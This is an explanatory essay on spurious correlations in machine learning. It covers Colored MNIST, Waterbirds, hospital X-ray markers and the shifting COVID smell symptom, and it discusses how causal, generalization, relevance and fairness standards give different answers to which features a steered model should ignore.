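# Who decides which features are spurious when steering a model

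## Features, correlations and what it means to steer a model

In machine learning, a spurious feature is a property of the input that predicts the right answer in the training examples but that a model should not rely on. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual example, a neural network trained on labelled photographs to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows happen to stand on grass and most of the camels on sand, so the network learns to label green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels. This shortcut works for nearly all the training photographs but fails on an easy picture of a cow on a beach.

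*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows the tags that a commercial image-recognition service gave to three photographs of cows. For a cow in an alpine pasture, the top tag was "cow", with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the top five tags included water, beach and seashore, but no animal. A third photograph, also by the water, was tagged "mammal" but not "cow". Newer models that take both images and text make similar mistakes. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) catalogues 124 such correlations, including one where an umbrella in a sunlit photograph can lead a model to answer that the weather is rainy. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) still treats links between objects and backgrounds as an unsolved problem.

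In the training photographs, grass and the animal's shape both go with the label "cow", and nothing marks either feature as illegitimate. Someone has to decide which one is wrong, and on what grounds. Almost everyone agrees that it is the background, and the answer seems too obvious to need justifying. It is less obvious whether a model that predicts a film's star rating from the text of a review may use the film's genre. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) says that this depends on the application and leaves the judgement to each analyst.

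### Features, labels and distributions

A feature is any property of the input that a model can use, such as an image's background, a text's length or the presence of the word "never". The label is the answer the model has to predict, here "cow" or "camel". The core feature is the one that the person specifying the task wants the model to rely on, here presumably the animal's shape. Calling another feature spurious means that the model should not rely on it, and that judgment requires a standard. Success in training cannot be the standard, because a spurious feature does predict the label in training.

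A distribution describes how often each combination of input and label occurs. The model learns from examples drawn from the training distribution, $P$, and the cases it meets in use come from the target distribution, $Q$. Any difference between the two is a distribution shift. If farmers start sending in pictures of cows on beaches, the pairing of cows with backgrounds changes, even though the cows look the same. Shifts can also come from the circumstances in which people use a system. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) note that socio-economic factors in clinics in Thailand reduced the accuracy of a detector of diabetic eye disease.

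Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization, or ERM. Given $n$ training examples, each an input $x_i$ with its label $y_i$, ERM looks for the model parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average error:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

The loss $\ell$ is a number that grows as the model's prediction gets worse. Every example counts equally, and the formula has no term for where an example came from or which feature the model used to get it right. A rule based on grass and a rule based on the animal's shape get the same score if their predictions are equally good on average. The theory that justifies ERM guarantees good predictions on new cases from $P$, given enough data, but does not cover cases from a different distribution $Q$.

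ERM ignores which environment each example came from, though this is often known. An environment is a labelled part of the data collected under its own set of conditions, such as at one hospital or in one year. Beery and colleagues used photographs from twenty motion-triggered wildlife cameras, each fixed in one place with its own nearly constant background, so each camera location can serve as an environment. In the cow example, Arjovsky and colleagues suppose that 80% of the cows in one environment stand in green pasture, and 90% in another because the pictures come from a different country. The link between cows and grass is strong in both environments but not equally strong, and you can see the difference by keeping the two sets of pictures separate.

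Machine learning researchers commonly shuffle their data so that the training and test sets look alike, which discards information about where each example came from. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a popular collection of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST mixed them so that both sets had a similar blend of writers. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), the method Arjovsky and colleagues propose, keeps data from different environments separate and trains for a representation on which the same classifier is optimal in every environment.

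### Arrows, interventions and the ways a correlation arises

Several standards for calling a feature spurious depend on causal structure, meaning which variables cause which others. People usually draw this structure as a graph with arrows from causes to effects. An arrow from altitude to temperature means that moving a weather station up a mountain would change the temperature it records, but heating the station would not change its altitude.

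Intervening on a variable means setting its value rather than observing it. Open umbrellas are good evidence of rain, but, as Schölkopf and colleagues point out, closing them does not stop it. A model that only has to guess the weather from street photographs can rely on umbrellas as long as people open them mainly when it rains. If someone hands out free parasols and people open them on dry days, the same cue can mislead the model.

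Two variables can go together without an arrow between them. One way is confounding, in which a common cause influences both. The number of storks is a reasonable predictor of human birth rates in Europe, and something like economic development might drive both numbers, in which case importing storks would do nothing for the birth rate. Another way is selection, in which the rule for admitting cases into the data creates the correlation. Veitch and colleagues imagine a collection restricted to films with at least 100 reviews: if only excellent horror films attract that many, while most romantic comedies do, then genre and score go together in the collection even if they are unrelated among films in general. Arjovsky and colleagues put the cows on grass down to selection too. (One could also tell a confounding story, in which climate determines both which animals live in a place and what grows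 there. The photographs would look much the same.)

A model predicts in the causal direction when it follows the arrows and predicts an effect from its causes. An example is predicting how many "helpful" votes a product review received from its text, since the text causes the votes. A model predicts in the anti-causal direction when it predicts a cause from its effects. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, use handwriting as their example. A person's intention to write a 7 produces the image, and the model has to infer the intention from the image.

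People do not always agree on the causal direction of a task. *Invariant Risk Minimization* closes with a dialogue between two fictional students, one of whom objects to the handwriting example. He argues that in most image-labelling work, a person looks at the pixels and then writes down a label, so the image causes the label and prediction is causal. The disagreement seems to be about what the label records. If it records the writer's intention, it came before the image, and if it records an annotator's reading, it came after. The same picture of a 7 labelled "7" can fit either causal graph, so a person has to know how the labels came about to pick the right one.

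### Colored MNIST

Photographs of cows make a poor laboratory, since nobody knows exactly how strongly the grass predicts the label. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore built a small artificial dataset, Colored MNIST, in which they set every correlation themselves. They start from MNIST's grayscale digits and process each image as follows:

- Give the image a preliminary label based on its digit: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
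- Flip that label with probability 0.25. The outcome is the final label, the one the model has to predict.
- Choose a colour code by copying the final label and then flipping the copy with a probability that depends on the environment: 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.
- Paint the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

The result is two features, shape and colour, whose agreement with the label is known exactly.

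| Environment | Shape agrees with the label | Colour agrees with the label |
|---|---|---|
| First training environment | 75% | 80% |
| Second training environment | 75% | 90% |
| Test environment | 75% | 10% |

The recipe also sets the direction of causation, so that the digit affects the label and the label affects the colour. Predicting the label from the digit's shape is therefore causal prediction. Predicting it from the colour is anti-causal, since changing the colour of a finished image would not change its label.

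ERM pools the two training environments. If they are equally large, colour agrees with the label in 85% of the pooled images and shape in 75%, so a model limited to one feature would do better with colour. A neural network can use both, but the most accurate rule for the training data still always predicts the label that colour indicates. Out of 10,000 pooled images, shape and colour indicate the same label in 6,750. In the other 3,250, colour matches the label in 2,125 and shape in 1,125, so following colour is correct in about 65% of the conflicts. Shape therefore affects only how confident the model should be. The same holds within each training environment alone, though the difference is small in the first one (per 1,000 images, colour is correct in 200 conflicts and shape in 150). In the test environment, this rule would be correct 10% of the time.

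The 25% label noise means that any method that only minimizes training error can reduce that error by using colour. Without the noise, shape would predict the label perfectly, and a network could reach zero training error while ignoring colour.

Ease of learning also affects which features a model relies on. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, a survey by Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), explains that a model trained by ERM tends to rely on a spurious attribute when it correlates strongly with the label and is easier to learn than the alternatives. Colour is very easy to learn because a few inked pixels reveal it, while telling a 4 from a 9 requires the arrangement of the strokes. Ease of learning matters more in the cow example than in Colored MNIST. An animal's shape may predict "cow" better than grass does, but a network can still rely on the grass because large green areas are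 simple to detect.

### Steering, and the points at which someone names a feature

If ordinary training produces a model that follows colour, somebody who wants it to follow shape has to intervene. In current research on language models, "steering" often has a narrow meaning. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) uses it for changes to a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes on the way from input to output. The paper contrasts steering with fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights, and with prompting, which changes its input. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) uses the word more widely, comparing "prompt-based" with "activation-based" steering. The widest sense covers any way of changing which features drive a model's behaviour, including training. This sense is the useful one for asking who decides which features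 are spurious, because selecting training images and editing activations both require a view about which feature is the wrong one. A statement of which features a model should use or ignore is called a feature specification. People make these specifications at several points in a model's life, sometimes without noticing.

The choice of data comes first. Whoever collects the photographs determines whether all the cows stand on grass, and can weaken the correlation between cows and grass by adding cows on beaches. Ye and colleagues also describe data augmentation, which makes altered copies of existing examples by rotating or cropping an image or adding noise to it. Whoever chooses an alteration decides what the model should ignore. Rotating an image and keeping its label treats orientation as irrelevant, which is fine for most photographs of cows but wrong for a handwritten 6, which can become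 a 9.

Someone may also steer a model by sorting its training data into groups. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made a dataset called Waterbirds by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds, with most waterbirds over water and most landbirds over land. They divided the images into four groups, one for each pairing of bird type and background, and trained models to minimize the loss on whichever group fares worst. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, so that group has little effect on the average loss that ERM minimizes, but worst-group training has to reduce the group's loss whenever it is the highest. Someone must pick out the background beforehand for the method to work, and Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that the groups come from prior knowledge of which attribute is spurious.

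Someone who divides data into environments doesn't have to name the spurious features. They record, for example, which hospital each scan came from, and an algorithm such as IRM works out which correlations vary between hospitals. They still choose how to split the data, and a split by hospital exposes different correlations from a split by year. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that splitting a dataset on arbitrary variables can introduce new spurious correlations and destroy the stable relation that the method is supposed to find.

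The choice of features can be left until the model is in use, when a user tells it in plain language what to attend to. In *Focus on This, Not That! Steering LLMs With Adaptive Feature Specification*, Lamb, Davies and colleagues (2024) train language models to follow instructions to focus on one named feature or ignore another. The user, who may never have seen the training data, then names the feature.

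Finally, someone can edit the model's activations. One common technique runs the model on contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", takes the difference between the resulting activations, and adds it to the activations while the model generates text. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) propose a more targeted procedure. They break a classifier's activations down into components that people can interpret, find those with the most influence on the output, and have a person delete any that seem irrelevant to the task. They test this on a classifier meant to recognize a person's profession from text, using training data in which gender predicts the profession label perfectly. Neither ERM nor a method that looks for the weaker correlation provides a basis for choosing between gender and profession on this data. "The problem with unintended signals is that they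 are *unintended*", Marks and colleagues write, and in their procedure the person reading the components decides which signals are intended.

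## What people mean by a spurious feature

Someone who deletes gender from a profession classifier could have several reasons. They may think that gender does not cause anyone's profession, or that the link between the two will be weaker where the model will be used. They may also think that gender is irrelevant, that a careful human reader would ignore it, or that guessing a person's job from their gender is unfair. All of these reasons lead to the same deletion, so it hardly matters which one the person has in mind. For other features the reasons conflict, and the model's behaviour depends on which meaning of "spurious" is used.

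### Not causal, or not expected to last

In statistics, a correlation is spurious when it is not causal. The two variables go together by chance or because a third variable influences both. The idea goes back at least to Karl Pearson and G. Udny Yule, who shaped how statisticians interpret correlation and examined cases where the usual inference goes wrong (Aldrich, *Correlations Genuine and Spurious in Pearson and Yule*, 1995).

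Some machine learning papers keep the statistical meaning. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) calls a link between a feature and a task spurious if it is statistical but not causal, such as the link between a blue background and a boat. It also proves that relying on such a link can improve predictions on new data from the training distribution. The lack of a causal link is therefore not enough to show that a model should ignore a feature. *Probing the Probes* (2025) uses a slightly different test and calls a feature spurious if it predicts a concept but is not causally necessary for it.

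Arjovsky and colleagues give a different, intuitive definition, in which a correlation seen in past data is spurious if we expect that it will not hold as before. This definition does not mention causes, although much of their paper tries to connect stability with causation.

### What 287 papers say

Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, studied what other researchers mean by "spurious". They searched for papers containing "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" or "shortcut" that had at least one citation and a freely available PDF, and found 713. They drew 200 at random, of which only 49 were usable (some of the others were about "shortcut connections", a component of neural networks), and added 16 more from the bibliographies. Bell and Wang each read and coded these 65 papers, then compared interpretations and agreed on a set of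 categories. They then applied the categories to the remaining 513 search results, 222 of which were relevant, bringing the total to 287 papers.

They call four of the categories "pragmatic frames", meaning ways of judging a correlation by what it does in practice. They separately counted papers that used a causal definition.

| Category | Correlations a model should use | Papers | Share of 287 |
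|---|---|---|---|
| Generalizability | Those that hold in unseen data | 126 | 44% |
| Relevance | Those relevant to the task | 104 | 36% |
| Harmfulness | Those that do no social or ethical harm | 80 | 28% |
| Human-likeness | Those a person would use for the same task | 53 | 18% |
| Causal | Those that reflect causation | 12 | 4% |

The counts add up to more than 287 because one paper can fall into several categories. Nagarajan and colleagues, for example, warn both that accuracy can drop when superficial features shift and that relying on these features can lead to unfair biases.

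The 12 is the most striking number, because very few of these papers use "spurious" in the statistical sense even though machine learning took the word from statistics. But the figure probably understates the influence of causal thinking. Bell and Wang quote Arjovsky and colleagues, whose method, IRM, draws heavily on causal theory, as an example of generalizability.

Bell and Wang studied published papers and did not observe researchers at work. They defend this choice by arguing that papers are most people's main view of the field, which seems fair, but they also note that researchers often leave "spurious" loosely defined and use these frames to motivate a solution. The counts therefore show which reasons researchers give in print. A paper that opened with a worry about stereotypes but measured only accuracy on a shifted test set would still count towards harmfulness. The search terms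 could also miss work that calls the same problem "dataset bias".

### Why Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid the word

Calling a feature "not causal" is ambiguous when the label causes the feature. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example in which a variable $X_1$ influences the label $Y$, and $Y$ influences $X_2$. They call the correlation between $X_2$ and $Y$ spurious because its strength varies between environments, even though $Y$ causes $X_2$.

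In a footnote to *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) object to the recent practice of calling any feature spurious if it correlates with the label without causing it. They write that the correlation is not spurious if the label causes the feature. Colour in Colored MNIST is an example, because it is assigned based on the label. The formal definition in *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) fits the stricter usage, because it requires evidence against a causal arrow in either direction between the feature and the label.

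Rosenfeld and colleagues drop the word and write about "invariant" and "environmental" features. In their model, a label $y$ is either $+1$ or $-1$, and both sets of features depend on it:

$$z_c = y\,\mu_c + \sigma_c\,\varepsilon_c, \qquad z_e = y\,\mu_e + \sigma_e\,\varepsilon_e$$

Here $\varepsilon_c$ and $\varepsilon_e$ are standard normal noise. The invariant features $z_c$ scatter around $\mu_c$ when the label is $+1$ and around $-\mu_c$ when it is $-1$, and the environmental features $z_e$ do the same around $\mu_e$ and $-\mu_e$. The only difference is that $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the same in every environment, while $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ can change. In the model as written, the label causes both sets of features, so we cannot tell them apart by the direction of causation.

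This vocabulary is cleaner, but it leaves out the "should not". We can know that a feature is environmental without knowing whether a model should ignore it. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that the most accurate classifier for a given environment uses the environmental features.

### Moonlight and tides

Bell and Wang give an example of a non-causal correlation that stays reliable. The moon's phase affects both the brightness of the night and the tidal range, the difference in height between high and low water. Brightness and tidal range are therefore correlated, but neither causes the other, so lighting a harbour with floodlights would not change its tides.

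According to NOAA's *Tidal Variations*, a guide from the US ocean and weather agency, the sun, moon and Earth line up at both new moon and full moon. The solar tide, which is about half the size of the lunar tide, then adds to it and makes the tidal range large. A week later, the sun and moon are at right angles and their effects partly cancel. A very dark night and a very bright one therefore both indicate a large range, while a half-lit moon indicates a small one.

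The correlation between night-time light and tides is spurious in the statistical sense, because the moon drives both. But nobody expects the moon to stop doing so, and Bell and Wang think a model that predicts tides from night-time light might do reasonably well. Cloud or street lighting would spoil the measurements, so the correlation is stable only under some conditions, though these are easy to state. The lack of a causal link is a weak objection to using the correlation for a forecast, but it would be a decisive one for someone who hoped to change the tide.

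### The metal marker in hospital X-rays

A standard example of a spurious feature is the small metal marker that technicians often place at the edge of a chest X-ray to show which side of the patient is which. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found that a network they had trained to tell which hospital system an X-ray came from responded to the marker. They inferred that a pneumonia detector could exploit the same cue. The example is usually told as a story about a network that was supposed to detect pneumonia and learned to look at the marker instead, which is roughly how Bell and Wang tell it.

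They had good grounds for this. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34.2% of the X-rays were labeled as pneumonia, against 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Zech and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). Ranking X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test set. A network trained on X-rays from both hospitals reached 0.931 on that set, but only 0.815 on X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana.

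The researchers then varied how strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia. They built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with the same overall rate of pneumonia. As the gap between the two hospitals' rates grew, the network scored higher on new X-rays from the same hospitals and lower on X-rays from Indiana. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the scores were 0.739 and 0.732. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641.

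Almost every definition counts the marker as spurious, because it does not cause pneumonia, pneumonia does not cause it, and it has nothing to do with lungs. The exception is generalizability, where the answer depends on where the model is used. The marker still predicts pneumonia in new patients from the same two hospitals, but it is not much use to a doctor, who already knows which hospital they are in. The jointly trained network scored 0.931 on the mixture, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH.

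The marker may also be the wrong feature to call spurious. The hospital causes the problem, and traces of it appear across most of the image. On average, about 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify the hospital system with at least 95% certainty, so cropping out the marker would leave most of the cue in place.

Zech and colleagues also discuss chest tubes, which are harder to classify. Doctors insert a tube to treat a collapsed lung, so X-rays labelled with that condition often show one, and a network may learn to find the tube. The disease does cause this feature, through its treatment, and the correlation may hold in hospitals everywhere. But the network would mostly find patients doctors have already diagnosed, and it could miss untreated patients in an emergency department because they have no tube. If the task is to find new cases, the tube is spurious by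 the standard of relevance, but it is spurious by the standard of generalizability only if someone thinks to include emergency patients in the target distribution.

### A symptom that became a weaker sign

Calling every feature that does not cause the label "spurious" would be a bad rule, because a diagnostic model could then not use any symptoms, which are effects of disease. Loss of smell, for example, is strongly associated with COVID-19. In *Variant-specific symptoms of COVID-19*, Whitaker, Elliott and colleagues (2022) compared questionnaires with swab tests from random samples of England's population, more than 1.5 million adults in all. They calculated odds ratios, which divide the odds of a positive test among people with a symptom by the odds among people without it. For loss or change of smell, the ratio was 49.7 with the original virus and 73.4 with the Delta variant. No other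 symptom had a higher ratio in either period.

The ratio then fell to 12.9 with the first Omicron variant, BA.1, and fever became the strongest sign. *Symptom prevalence, duration, and risk of hospital admission* (Menni, Valdes and colleagues, 2022) found a similar drop among vaccinated users of a symptom-tracking app. The study matched 4,990 people infected while Delta was dominant with 4,990 infected while Omicron was. In the Delta group, 52.7% reported losing their sense of smell, compared with 16.7% in the Omicron group.

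Loss of smell was a real effect of the infection throughout this period, so it was never spurious under the strict causal definition that Rosenfeld and colleagues defend. Under the definition from Arjovsky and colleagues, it arguably became spurious when Omicron arrived, because the correlation no longer held in the same way. But an odds ratio of 12.9 is still large. A model trained on Delta cases would give the symptom too much weight, but ignoring it would discard good evidence. The phrase "will not hold as before" covers correlations that have weakened, vanished or reversed, and these call for different responses depending on the target distribution.

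### A reliable predictor that people reject

European insurers used to charge men and women different prices. EU law allowed this where accurate actuarial data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk, as the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights explains in its case summary *CJEU*. In March 2011 the EU's highest court ruled against the practice. DW's *Gender-based premiums* (2011) reports that the court considered using gender as a risk factor discriminatory, although women are statistically less likely to have car accidents. The European Commission (2012) expected prices to rise for young women buying car insurance and fall for men buying term-life insurance.

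The court did not need to find that the statistics were wrong or about to change. The objection to using sex in a pricing model would have been the same even if the model had been accurate for years, and more data or a better causal graph would not resolve it.

Researchers mean different things when they call a correlation harmful. Bell and Wang describe systems for detecting toxic comments, which can learn that mentions of minority groups predict abuse. The correlation is real, because these groups do attract a lot of abuse, but a model that uses it also flags innocent comments containing words like "gay" or "lesbian". The harm comes from these mistakes, so a more accurate model would cause less of it. In CelebA, a popular collection of celebrity photographs, 95% of the images of blond people show women, so models use gender to predict hair colour. Researchers call this correlation spurious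 because gender is a sensitive attribute, although Bell and Wang think it is unlikely to cause significant representational harm (harm from how a group is portrayed).

### Facts about the world, about deployment and about values

Whether a correlation is causal is a fact about the world and does not depend on how someone will use the model. For example, moonlight is correlated with the tides but does not cause them. This is true even though people still have to agree on whether an effect of the label counts as spurious, and finding out what causes what can be very hard.

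Whether a correlation will hold depends on where and when the model is deployed, so the question can't be answered until someone names the target distribution. Bell and Wang note that researchers rarely do. They also point out that requiring a model to generalize to every possible distribution would make all correlations spurious, since some possible distribution breaks each of them. Once someone names the target, such as particular hospitals or years, the question becomes empirical, though the data to settle it may not exist yet.

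Relevance depends on what the task is for, and a person has to decide that. One photograph in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, shows someone holding up a fish. The label is "tench", a species of fish, and the list of possible labels includes "scuba diver" but not "angler". The person is irrelevant only because of how somebody drew up the list. Choosing which purpose to serve is a value judgement in a broad sense, and facts can then show whether a feature such as a chest tube serves that purpose.

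If a spurious feature is one that humans do not use, calling a feature spurious depends on both a fact about people and a decision that the model should imitate them. Psychologists can study which cues people use, though Bell and Wang cite evidence that visual perception differs substantially between societies. Zech and colleagues trained networks that could tell emergency-department X-rays from ward X-rays perfectly, and the researchers noticed some of the differences, such as inverted colours, only when they went back and looked at the images. A rule against cues that humans do not use would exclude those differences, but it would also exclude a genuine sign of disease that no radiologist had ever noticed.

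Calling a correlation harmful is a value judgement even when everyone agrees on its consequences, and people often disagree about the values. For the profession classifier, better data might show that gender predicts profession equally well everywhere the model will run. That would remove one reason for deleting gender, but someone who thinks it is unfair to guess a person's profession from their gender would still want it deleted.

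## How the target distribution decides whether a feature helps or harms

If nobody has a moral objection to a feature and the only question is whether using it will make a model more accurate, the answer depends on the target distribution. Colored MNIST is a simple example. The digit's shape agrees with the label in 75% of images in every environment. Let $q$ be the rate at which colour agrees with the label in the target. A model that follows shape is right 75% of the time and a model that follows colour is right at rate $q$, so following colour is more accurate than following shape only when $q$ is above 0.75.

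A model that knows $q$ does not have to pick one feature. It can start from odds of 3 to 1 in favour of the label that shape indicates, then multiply those odds by $q/(1-q)$ if colour indicates the same label, or divide by it if colour indicates the other one. (This works because the two labels are about equally common and, for a given label, errors in shape and errors in colour are independent.)

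| Target rate $q$ | Accuracy of following colour | Best accuracy if $q$ is known | Chance that shape is right when colour agrees with it | Chance that shape is right when colour disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 90%, by following colour | 96% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 80%, by following colour | 92% | 43% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 75%, by following shape | 82% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 75%, by following shape | 75% | 75% |
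| 0.1 | 10% | 90%, by reading colour backwards | 25% | 96% |

Colour is useless only when it matches the label at a rate of 0.5. At 0.6 it never changes the model's answer, but it does affect how confident the model should be, which matters to someone who sends doubtful cases to a human. At 0.1 colour is as informative as at 0.9, for anyone who knows that the association is reversed.

The harm therefore comes from learning a weight for colour at one value of $q$ and applying it at another. In the pooled training environments $q$ is 0.85, so a model that learns the correct odds from them will be 94% confident whenever shape and colour indicate the same label. In the test environment $q$ is 0.1, and the model will be right in only 25% of those cases.

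Most real shifts are milder than a reversal. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a shift of size $t$. A model predicts a simplified measure of skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms. This outcome is the sum of the causes plus random noise, and each symptom is the outcome plus more noise, all with variance 1. In the target population, one symptom moves by $t$ for reasons unrelated to the disease, perhaps because the patients have different skin tones.

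A predictor that uses only the causes has a mean squared error of 1 whatever $t$ is, and adding the symptom that stays put reduces this to 1/2. A predictor that uses all four features in effect averages three estimates of the outcome: the sum of the causes and the two symptoms. Moving one symptom by $t$ moves this average by $t/3$, so the error is

$$\frac{1}{3} + \frac{t^2}{9}.$$

Using every feature gives the best predictions until $t$ reaches $\sqrt{3/2}$, about 1.22, and still beats using only the causes until $t$ reaches about 2.45, nearly two and a half times the standard deviation of the symptom's own noise. The moving symptom is unstable at any $t$ above zero, but a doctor who dropped it would get worse predictions when the shift is small.

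### Choosing a rule without knowing q

People usually don't know $q$ in advance, but they may know its range. If $q$ is between 0.8 and 1, following colour is right at least 80% of the time, so it beats the 75% from following shape wherever $q$ falls in that range. If $q$ can be anything from 0 to 1, following colour could be wrong every time, while following shape is still right 75% of the time. No rule that combines the two can guarantee more, because $q$ might be 0.5, where no rule can do better than 75%. The same limit applies to any range that includes a value between 0.25 and 0.75.

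Those comparisons use a worst-case goal, which measures a rule by its accuracy in the least favourable target. An average-case goal weights each target by how likely it is. Suppose there is a 90% chance that $q$ is 0.9 and a 10% chance that it is 0.1. The expected accuracy of following colour is 82%, so colour is the better rule under the average-case goal and shape is better under the worst-case goal. Two people could agree on all these numbers and still choose different rules. Someone sorting holiday photographs might well follow colour and accept the 10% risk of low accuracy. Someone supplying ten hospitals might choose shape, because with colour they would probably expect one hospital to get a model that is wrong nine times in ten.

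*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood et al., 2023) finds the same division in research on domain generalization, which aims to train models for environments that have no training data. Early methods aimed for good average performance and used every informative feature, while later ones aimed for robustness and kept only features whose relation to the label is stable.

The usual theoretical argument for causal features is also a worst-case argument. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, set it out as follows. Assume that the model observes all the direct causes of the label $Y$, that the mechanism producing $Y$ from them never changes, and that interventions can change the features $X$ by any amount. Let $\mathcal{Q}$ be the set of distributions that such interventions can produce. Then the parameters that describe the causal mechanism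 solve

$$\theta_{\text{causal}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}\left[\ell(Y, f_\theta(X))\right],$$

where the supremum picks the target with the highest expected loss. No other predictor has a lower worst-case error over $\mathcal{Q}$. But the theorem does not rule out a much better predictor for a target with mild shifts, and Nastl and Hardt's own simulations support earlier findings that causal features win only when the shift is strong.

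### Why no predictor works everywhere

The 75% guarantee in Colored MNIST depends on shape keeping its relation to the label. If that relation can change too, shape and colour might each agree with the label half the time, independently, in the target distribution. In that case no classifier can beat guessing, so the best possible guarantee is 50%.

If a predictor for a two-label task always gives the same answer to the same input, it will be wrong every time on a target distribution in which every input has the label it does not choose. Such a target may be absurd, but ruling it out requires an assumption about how the target resembles the training data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) makes the general point that, without any data from the test environment, one has to assume that some statistical relation is the same there as in training.

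Choosing causal features is one such assumption, and it can fail. Nastl and Hardt mention evidence that smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but helped much less in California. Class size may be a cause in both states, but a model trained in Tennessee would overestimate the benefit of small classes in California.

### What causal features cost on real data

Nastl and Hardt tested causal features on 16 prediction tasks with tabular data on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task had several domains (another word for environments). They sorted the features using published research and the help of a medical practitioner. A feature counted as causal only if it almost certainly influenced the outcome and it was hard to argue that the outcome influenced the feature. A wider "arguably causal" set added features whose influence was plausible or ran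 both ways. In the diabetes task, for example, education and former smoking were causal, obesity was arguably causal, and high blood pressure was an effect.

They then trained many kinds of model on each set of features, chose among them using data from the training domains, and tested them in a new domain. Models with all the features had the highest accuracy in all 16 tasks, within error bars, both in the training domains and in the new one. Models with the arguably causal features were also more accurate than those with only the strictly causal ones in all 16 tasks. Causal features did not make accuracy more stable either. In seven tasks, accuracy dropped significantly less between domains with all the features. The causal features did better on this measure only for hospital mortality, where the model just predicted the majority label.

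Nastl and Hardt were most surprised by the features that the outcome causes. In the five tasks with such features, models using only them did no better in the training domains than a model that always gave the same answer, and in two of those tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. But adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks.

Some of this gap comes from the size of the causal sets. Two intensive-care tasks had five causal features out of 7,491, and in seven of the 16 tasks the causal models did little more than predict the majority label. So few features often can't predict much, whether or not they are causal. The comparison is still a fair test of the advice to use only known causes, because anyone who followed that advice on these datasets would have ended up with a similarly small set.

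### Were the shifts too mild?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, looked at three of the tasks where the causal features had lost by most. Several of the features labelled causal turned out to be among the least stable. In the income task, the relation between income and either birthplace or race changed a lot between domains, while many non-causal features barely changed. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that Nastl and Hardt either misclassified some features or missed confounders. (Nastl and Hardt had checked that misclassifying any single feature would not change their result, but a missing confounder is harder to check for.)

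Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the outcome is

$$y = ax + s\,\mathbf{b}^{\top}\mathbf{r} + \text{noise},$$

where $x$ is the causal feature, $\mathbf{r}$ holds the non-causal ones, and $s$ is 1 in training. When $s$ stayed at 1 in the target, the model with all the features won, and when $s$ flipped to $-1$, the causal model won. Some algebra fills in the values between. If $x$ and $\mathbf{r}$ are unrelated and average zero, leaving out $\mathbf{r}$ adds an error proportional to $s^2$, while keeping the old weights adds one proportional to $(1-s)^2$. The old weights are better whenever $s$ is above 1/2, so these correlations can lose almost half their strength and still be worth using exactly as before.

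In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) criticize most popular benchmarks because models that are more accurate on the training distribution are also more accurate on the target, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". If a spurious correlation were harmful in the target, the models that exploited it best should do worse there. According to an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), a useful test needs a target that reverses the correlation or makes it a much noisier signal. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) cites work on NICO++, a newer image benchmark, showing that earlier image datasets also had a problem, as they covered only a narrow range of shifts.

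Averages can also hide failures. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used benchmarks for groups of similar test examples on which better training accuracy went with worse target accuracy. They found such groups, some containing over half of the test set. A search for bad subsets will tend to find some, so their existence alone is weak evidence. The result is harder to dismiss because of the groups' size and because the examples in them had something recognizable in common.

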